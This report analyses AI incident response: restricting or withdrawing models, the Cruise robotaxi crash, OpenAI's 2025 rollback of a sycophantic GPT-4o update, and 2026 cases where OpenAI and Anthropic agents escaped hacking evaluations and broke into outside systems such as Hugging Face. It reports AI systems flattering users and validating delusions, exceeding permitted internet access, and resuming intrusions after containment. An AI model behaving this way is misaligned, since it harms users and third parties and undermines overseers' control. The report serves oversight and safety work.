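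The pause also avoids only part of the risk. Models already on sale remain available, and an unreleased model can still be stolen or cause harm while the company's own staff use it. Anthropic separately said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. The value of the release pause will depend largely on how the company decides that its filters have improved enough. If it sets that standard before testing them, as the bank did for restoring its assistant, the cost of waiting will have less influence on the decision.

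## Plans for restricting or withdrawing a model after release

A company can restrict a model after release if it still controls access to it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early and detailed proposal for how to do this, based on the premise that tests before release miss some dangers. NIST's Manage 2.4 already called for a way to deactivate a failing system. *Deployment corrections* added a range of measures short of deactivation and explained how to prepare to use them.

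Companies have since adopted some measures of this kind. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and the company's Control Room can stop research models. But experts still see a gap across the field. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among possible improvements to AI security. Some of the researchers work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations.

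### From blocking one user to shutting the model down

Blocking an account is the mildest measure. It stops someone the company has already caught, takes minutes and doesn't affect other users. However, the person can open another account, and the company may be unable to identify someone who reaches the model through another firm's app. The company can also restrict the service to an approved list of users. This helps when it can't tell who is misusing the model, but it cuts off everyone the company has not vetted. The company can do this quickly only if it drew up the list beforehand.

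Limiting how often people can use a model slows misuse that depends on volume. Suppose a propagandist needs 100,000 messages a day and the company caps each account at 100 an hour. One account can then produce only 2,400 a day, so the propagandist needs 42 accounts, which are easier to notice than one. The company can impose a cap within minutes. It will not affect a person who sends ten messages an hour, but a business product that sends thousands will stop working. A cap is useless against misuse that needs only one answer, such as instructions for making a poison.

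The next option is to remove a capability or feature. The company can filter the model's output, disconnect its tools, stop customers from fine-tuning it or shorten its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Engineers can change these settings within minutes or hours if they built the controls in advance. The disruption to customers depends on the feature. With a shorter context window, every prompt above the new limit fails, so a law firm that submits whole contracts might lose the service entirely. Training a model not to use a dangerous ability takes much longer, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual method steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing the ability.

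A company can also bar certain uses, such as those in which a mistake could kill someone. It can announce the rule in a day, but enforcing it takes longer because the company has to find out what its customers are doing. A customer who lies about the purpose can continue until someone notices. Customers who comply may lose a product they built around the model.

Shutting the model down stops every harm that depends on the company's service, including harms nobody has identified, but all users lose the service. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. A hospital that had used a model for two years might have no substitute ready,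 so the company supplying the model would find it much harder to decide to withdraw it.

Having several measures lets a company act before it can justify a shutdown. But a targeted measure works only if the company understands the problem. Otherwise, it is safer to start with a broad restriction and relax it as the facts become clear. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a developer under attack considers keeping its model available to vetted customers but decides to cut off everyone, because the attackers could break into the vetted accounts.

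### Preparing to act

Preparation begins with threat models, which trace how a harm could develop from a weakness, such as a poorly protected account, to the final damage. The company then chooses triggers, the observations that will set off a response. For biological weapons, O'Brien and colleagues suggest acting on evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by similar methods. The harmless case gives an earlier warning, which matters because restricting the model after someone has designed the pathogen cannot undo the design.

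A poorly chosen trigger can delay the response. In another of the paper's scenarios, a model with internet access starts diverting customers' requests to its own project at one in the morning, and 15% of answers no longer fit the question. The company automatically restricts the service when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only a tenth of the wrong answers, because software uses the rest. Even if everyone who sees a wrong answer complains, the complaint rate is only 1.5%. It reaches 3% about an hour later, when the share of wrong answers has doubled to 30%. An automatic check on whether answers fit their questions could have detected the problem sooner.

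A plan has to name someone who has the authority to order a full shutdown at any hour. For example, a company's playbook might let the leader of the night team order one alone when the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. Some failures happen too fast for a person to stop. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in under an hour because of faulty software. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic responses for failures this fast. The triggers have to be set carefully, because frequent false alarms interrupt the service and lead staff to ignore warnings.

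Contracts can also discourage a shutdown. A company that guarantees 99.9% availability can be offline for only about 43 minutes a month without breaking its contract, which gives it a reason to restore a dangerous model too soon. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for emergencies and a requirement that customers in critical fields keep a fallback. They also suggest that companies could pool their losses in a mutual fund, as shipowners do. This would reduce the losses of a careful company whose customers leave for a competitor that kept its model running.

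### When the cause is the model's behaviour

Much of this approach comes from cybersecurity. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's general guidance, known as SP 800-61 Revision 3. An organisation prepares by setting policies, identifying its risks and protecting its systems. It then detects incidents, responds to them and recovers, applying lessons as soon as it learns them. NIST's 2012 version treated response as an occasional task for a separate team because recovery usually took a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

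The response begins with containment, followed by eradication, which deals with the cause, and recovery, which returns systems to normal. Containment is much the same for a faulty model as for a hacked computer, but eradication differs. In cybersecurity, eradication means deleting malicious software, disabling stolen accounts and closing the weakness the attacker used. If a chatbot flatters users because of how its developer trained it, there is no intruder to remove and perhaps no faulty line of code to correct.

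The fault may also be hard to reproduce, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts. An engineer who tries it 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may dismiss the report. The engineer would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and roughly as many attempts without a dangerous answer to be confident that a repair worked.

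Recovery usually relies on a clean backup or a patch. An earlier version of a model may have the same fault, so the developer has to test it before switching back to it. Retraining takes longer than installing a patch and can introduce new faults, so containment may have to last for weeks. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each measure will be in place, for example hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one. Customers might tolerate a complete shutdown for an afternoon, but they would need a restricted service or a substitute during retraining.

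Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue in an isolated environment so they can learn more about the attack, although Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can be dangerous. There is usually less reason to take that risk with a faulty model, because engineers can study a private copy while the public version is off.

A report of a malfunction may also never reach the response team. NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and violations of law or security policy. Bad medical advice from a chatbot that is working as built may not qualify, so a security team could close the report without passing it on. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes extending organisations' existing incident response to AI malfunctions.

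In-Q-Tel's advice to write a short-term containment plan before deployment applies to malfunctions as well as attacks. Brennen also lists nine topics for an organisation's response policy. Four cover who takes part, who makes decisions during an incident, who is accountable for the response and who will revise the policy. The other five cover how to rank incidents by urgency, how to reproduce and verify them, when to watch and when to intervene, how to keep custody of the affected systems and data, and what to communicate.

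In-Q-Tel tests such arrangements in a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. In one scenario, a data scientist finds bias in a deepfake detector that people are using to check whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is real. The players have no attacker to expel, and if they switch the detector off, someone still has to judge the video without it.

### Companies that deploy another firm's model

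A deployer often cannot retrain or inspect the model it uses, but it can contain a failure in its own product without access to the model's parameters. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, suggests measures that depend on the system's design. A deployer can tighten the filters on a simple chatbot, erase the memory of one that remembers past conversations, quarantine suspect documents in the collection a chatbot draws on, or disable an agent's tools.

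The Coalition makes developers responsible for a model's basic robustness and built-in safeguards, and deployers responsible for filters in their own applications and for detecting incidents. In its sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries out the order, and lawyers advise. The commander should not have to wait for the lawyers' advice before acting, because a failure that happens overnight would then continue until they start work.

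Because a model may not give the same answer twice, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends preserving the original output along with the prompt and settings. It also recommends copying the evidence before containing the system, which is dangerous if the system is hurting people in the meantime. A deployer that records this information continuously doesn't have to delay containment to collect it, but it then has to protect its customers' privacy.

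The Coalition recommends discussion exercises every quarter and a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident. It lists declining accuracy and harmful output as incidents, but all six of its sample playbooks concern attacks, so deployers will have to write their own playbooks for other failures.

### A written plan for a foreseeable failure

A hypothetical pharmacy chain uses another company's model in an assistant that answers 5,000 questions a day. About 1,000 of them concern doses. The assistant can also renew or cancel repeat prescriptions. The pharmacy knows that it may sometimes state the wrong dose, and has written this plan:

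| Stage | What the pharmacy does |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A pharmacist confirms a single wrong dose that could seriously harm someone, or two less serious errors in the daily sample of 200 dose answers. |
| First hour | The duty pharmacist turns off dose answers without asking anyone's permission, and the assistant refers those questions to a telephone line staffed by pharmacists. A colleague phones the customer who received the wrong dose. An engineer asks 20 test questions. If the assistant still gives a dose, the duty pharmacist shuts it down completely. The engineer saves the logs, settings and model version. |
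| First day | Staff compare all dose answers since the last sample without errors with a medical reference, then phone the affected customers, starting with those on the most dangerous medicines. The incident lead informs the model's developer, checks whether the law requires a report and posts a notice for customers. |
| Recovery | Engineers correct the cause or return to an earlier version that has passed the same tests. The chief pharmacist approves the assistant's return after it answers a new set of questions within the agreed error limit. For the first week, it gives doses to only 5% of customers, and pharmacists check every answer. |

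The most urgent task after stopping the answers is to phone the customer, who may be about to take the medicine. Finding the cause comes after the first hour. The test questions check that the setting has taken effect, which the duty pharmacist needs to know before relying on it. Turning off only dose answers keeps the assistant available for the other 4,000 questions a day.

Staff can use the saved logs to find the other customers at risk. If a model change ten days earlier made one in 500 dose answers wrong, the assistant has given about 20 wrong doses in 10,000 answers. Software can compare the recorded answers with the reference and flag likely errors within minutes.

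### What still works when nobody foresaw the failure

One of the Coalition for Secure AI's example incidents involves a home assistant that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks". Suppose the pharmacy's assistant develops a similar fault after an update, one that nobody at the pharmacy had listed, and cancels customers' repeat prescriptions when they thank it.

Much of the plan would then be useless. The assistant's dose answers are correct, so the daily sample would not reveal the fault. Turning off those answers would not stop the cancellations, and the assistant could pass the test for returning to service with the fault still present.

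The pharmacy would eventually learn of the problem from complaints, but many customers would notice only when their tablets ran out. It would find the problem sooner if it also monitored what the assistant does. If customers normally cancel 40 prescriptions a day and the number jumps to 400, someone should investigate even without a theory about the cause.

The duty pharmacist could stop the failure the same day if their authority to act covers more than wrong doses. A full shutdown would be the safest first step. Once engineers had traced the problem to the assistant's actions, they could disable its access to prescriptions and let it answer questions again.

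The telephone line would still work as a fallback if its staff could also renew prescriptions. A pharmacy that had planned only for dose questions might not have given them access to the prescription system. The preserved evidence would also help, but only if the logs included the assistant's actions as well as its words. Staff could then find and restore each cancelled prescription before the customer ran out of medicine.

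NIST acknowledges in its guidance that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff to handle model behaviour that no one has yet identified, and giving them general thresholds for severity, temporary measures to use during an investigation and a person to call. A company can rehearse this by presenting staff with a failure that the plan doesn't cover.

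### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A fallback can itself cause harm, as happened with a driverless taxi in San Francisco. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had programmed its cars to pull over after certain collisions so that they would reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car.

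Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined two investigation reports, one legal and one technical, into a single timeline:

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph. Its front wheel then ran over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stopped with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over. |
| Within 5 | Staff at a remote assistance centre connected to the car, which was already moving. |
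| 5.8 | The car detected that a wheel was slipping and began to slow down. |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest. It had dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The woman survived with severe injuries. The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if her trapped body had not caused a wheel to slip. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own location.

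Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, since a stationary car can block traffic or cause another crash. Stranded Cruise cars had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. But pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the car began to do so a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any person could check. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. The wait would have blocked a lane for a short time.

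Cruise's human response also failed. The company had a playbook for serious incidents, but at least one employee said staff had abandoned it as "too manually intensive", according to the report Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise classified it as minor. Contractors at the scene saw blood and skin along the car's path, but staff in the company's online "war room" did not receive a clear message about the dragging until 3:45 the next morning. By then, senior staff were focused on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first impact.

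Cruise also left the rest of its fleet on the road after the crash. The chief executive called the crash extremely rare, and it was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That record was weak evidence of what another car would do with a person trapped underneath, because this had not happened before. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met state and federal regulators on October 3. Staff played or tried to play the full video, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company also left it out of its one-day and ten-day written reports to the federal road safety agency. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings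 left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. According to Koopman, the main reason Cruise had to stop operating was arguably the incomplete disclosure rather than the crash.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a charge while a company meets conditions (Claims Journal, 2024). A response plan should therefore make someone responsible for telling regulators the worst known fact directly and for correcting earlier statements as soon as they prove incomplete.

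### Models that nobody can recall

Cruise could recall its cars because it controlled them, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control copies that other people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their proposal because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable. Developers also cannot control a copy of a closed model if someone steals its parameters.

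The developer of a downloadable model can remove the download, warn users and publish a corrected version. Careful users may install it, but old copies still work, and someone who wants the dangerous ability has no reason to update. Cloud companies can do more, because most large-scale AI services run on their computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies check who rents large amounts of computing power and help shut down dangerous uses.

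Suppose people are running 10,000 copies of a model, and the cloud companies hosting 9,000 of them agree to shut those copies down. This is a large reduction for a harm that needs thousands of copies, such as mass disinformation, but it may achieve very little against a harm that needs only one, since the people most determined to avoid control are probably running some of the remaining 1,000. For example, cloud companies could not shut down the kind of computer worm that the University of Toronto demonstrated, which is powered by models on local machines.

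Open-weight models also protect users from a supplier's decision to withdraw a service. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it, or return to an earlier version it has saved. But the hospital also has to monitor the model itself and decide when to stop using it.

A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the parameters. Before publishing them, it could offer the model only through its own service, where it can see how people use the model and still correct or remove it. Researchers and businesses that want their own copies would have to wait, and this trial would reveal only the failures that occurred during it. Users could also remove the developer's safeguards after publication, so the trial should include tests of the model without them.

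## OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and within days reverted to an earlier version because the new one flattered its users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. No attacker was involved and OpenAI did not intend the result, but researchers had described this kind of failure years earlier.

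### A known failure of language models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or harmful. A sycophantic model may praise a bad business plan or, more seriously, agree with a user who wrongly believes that the neighbours are spies.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They found a likely cause in how developers train assistants, which relies partly on people's judgements of which answer is better. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched a user's views, and sometimes even preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

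The sycophancy was foreseeable, since OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it before the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

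Sycophancy remains common. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training as an assistant sometimes did. When the user suggested a different answer, most of these assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

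### From release to rollback

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's second and longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users' reactions, and MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports how far the rollback had progressed on Tuesday.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began to release the update. |
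| Friday, April 25 | OpenAI completed the release. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users began to complain right away. |
| Saturday, April 26 | Staff monitored early use and feedback. |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. |
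| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones. OpenAI published its first account. |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI published its second account. |

Much of the flattery was comic. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT said the plan had potential. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could endanger users' mental health.

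### Why the update made the model more sycophantic

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether it is safe. The weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

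The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. Lowering this weight to 70% leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.68 to 0.62, and an engineer who tested that change alone would see no problem. A second change of the same size, to 60%, puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.66 to 0.64.

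OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them into one model, so the checks on the combined model were its best chance of finding the fault.

### Why the checks missed it

The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the release process.

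The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model and staff compare its results with the old model's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This was weak evidence that HH was safe, because the A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. The training and the test therefore shared a weakness, like the two filters in the first section's example. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then score well on a test that uses those ratings.

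Only the least formal check picked up the problem. Before each launch, experienced staff talk with the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that HH felt slightly off. The two main accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning about sycophancy.

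OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". It had no measurement of sycophancy, so good scores on other tests were no reason to dismiss the negative impressions of a few testers. The decision had some justification, because impressions are subjective and a company that withheld every update that a few testers disliked would release very little. But OpenAI could have postponed the launch until it had a test for sycophancy, which employees were already working on.

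### How well the response worked

OpenAI relied heavily on the public to detect the problem. The user feedback it monitored after the release included a large number of complaints, many of them on social media. Its usage figures would probably have made the update look successful, because people returned more often to the flattering model. The company was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, and its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations.

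Public complaints are also a biased sample, because a user who asks about soggy cereal can see that the praise is absurd and post a screenshot, while someone whose delusion ChatGPT has just confirmed may be grateful and tell nobody. The month before the update, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. A system that counted only complaints would have missed these emails because they were written as praise.

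Containment was the strongest part of the response. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the day it recognised the problem, without waiting to learn the cause. Such a change is quick but, as the company later acknowledged, has a more limited effect than retraining, so starting the rollback the next day was sensible. However, the update had been fully deployed for about two days before the first countermeasure. A slower release might have exposed fewer people, but only if staff had read what the first users wrote in addition to tracking their clicks.

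Recovery was incomplete because the version OpenAI restored, a late March update known as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It also adjusted GG's system prompt, but it had no established way to check that the result was good enough because its release process did not include a sycophancy test.

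OpenAI's communication improved during the week. Altman had praised the update on X, but the company made no formal announcement and gave few details in its release notes. The software developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). The second account is unusually frank about the decision to launch. However, neither account mentions any attempt to find or contact people whom the update had encouraged to do something harmful. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas", and users who had received such support needed a direct correction more than an explanation of reward signals.

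### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

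OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy, which is the easiest of its promises to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on August 7, reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training and the test was similar. Preliminary measurements on real conversations are more convincing, and they showed that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

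That test did not cover every related problem. In October 2025 OpenAI published results from new tests that used difficult cases to measure how ChatGPT responded to emotional reliance and mental health problems. The default GPT-5 model from August followed the company's policies in only 51% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27% of the mental-health cases. An update on October 3 raised these figures to 98% and 93%. OpenAI then added both subjects to its standard safety testing for future models.

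It is harder to establish whether OpenAI would block a launch because of a model's personality. The delays it has made public concerned other dangers. For example, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) linked the company's August 2026 pause to concerns about hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must now pass before the company's employees use it, so some behavioural tests can stop a deployment. Outsiders seldom hear about a chatbot update that never launched, so the lack of a public example does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

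The commercial pressure behind the April decision also remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal safely, but a rise in daily use had also helped make HH look like a success.

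### What plaintiffs allege and what courts have decided

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The timing alone does not establish that ChatGPT caused the crises.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that, according to the company, the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

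In February 2026, the Superior Court of California grouped this case with 11 others (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The lawyers who requested this allege that "heightened sycophancy" was among the features that made users psychologically dependent on ChatGPT. The order is procedural, and the court made no finding on that claim. In October, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits. They allege that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and increase engagement, and they cite sycophancy as evidence, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

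The withdrawn update was in general use for only about four days. If someone had used ChatGPT for months, a court would also have to consider the versions before and after that update, so a ruling against OpenAI would not necessarily be about the April update.

### The cost of removing GPT-4o

The April rollback caused little disruption because few people had come to rely on a model that was a few days old. GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT for 15 months when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some subscribers told OpenAI they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, while others felt they had lost a friend.

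When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it again offered a model whose sycophancy score was nearly three times that of its replacement. One defence is that subscribers now chose the model, whereas in April everyone had received the flattering update by default. But the people most determined to keep an agreeable chatbot may also be the most exposed to its risks. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. It is unclear from the study whether heavy use caused those outcomes or people who were already struggling used ChatGPT more.

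The second removal was more gradual. OpenAI first made newer models warmer and let users choose a tone such as "Friendly". On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that share applied to the 800 million weekly users that the Times had reported in November, it would be about 800,000 people.

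Two weeks' notice did not prevent distress among users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some tried to recreate the model for themselves. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers after February 13, so its removal from ChatGPT did not end its use in other companies' products.

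## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems

In the incidents that came to light in summer 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their limits and entered the systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test. The victims did not know whom to complain to, unlike the people GPT-4o had flattered, who could complain to OpenAI. The two companies often did not know about these intrusions, in one case for nearly two months.

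### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, from which most of these dates come:

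| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that it did not have to stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it. |
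| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | Another alert reached OpenAI's security staff. They began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. |
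| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The two companies connected their investigations only when they compared evidence and found the same stolen credentials in both. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it found out and told the public the next day. Most of the delay came earlier, when OpenAI had warnings but had not understood them.

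The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the break-in. The security tool had worked, and the staff on call correctly identified the source. Their advice is understandable, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. A better rule would have been to stop any test that affected a system outside its boundary, so that the staff did not have to decide whether the behaviour was normal.

The response on July 5 had a different weakness, because the intruder was the model under test. OpenAI repaired the flaw that the agents had used and removed their access, which is the usual way to deal with an intruder. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. But OpenAI started testing the model again two days later, and the agents were back on the internet by July 8. OpenAI acknowledges that the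 leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how the agents had been behaving, although one of its teams had seen signs of it in May.

Containment also took longer than the public timeline suggests. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on July 20 and reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by July 23. It stopped training and running the model itself on July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. To withdraw a model quickly, a company needs an up-to-date list of everywhere the model is running, and keeping that list beforehand is much easier than compiling it during an emergency.

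OpenAI has since added a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. It is defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Monitors now cover more research work, and OpenAI aims to have staff notified within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas on June 27 the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

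OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident. A fairer test would be a failure that its designers had not seen. Outsiders have had some opportunity to check OpenAI's account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that two research organisations, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, published their own technical reports on the same day as OpenAI.

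### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had similarly gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the configuration of another company's test environment had connected them to the internet.

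Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing records of past tests. TechSpot reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. To catch failures this rare, a company has to search every record or set an alarm for the specific event, such as a connection to an outside address.

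A review of old records can alert victims that they have something to repair and prompt others to look, but it cannot contain an ongoing break-in. Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews. Its own review was incomplete, since the company disclosed a fourth incident on September 9.

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that Anthropic's September assessment contradicts the one it gave in July. In September, Anthropic judged that the models had been misinformed and had also behaved badly. They had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what they did in these four cases.

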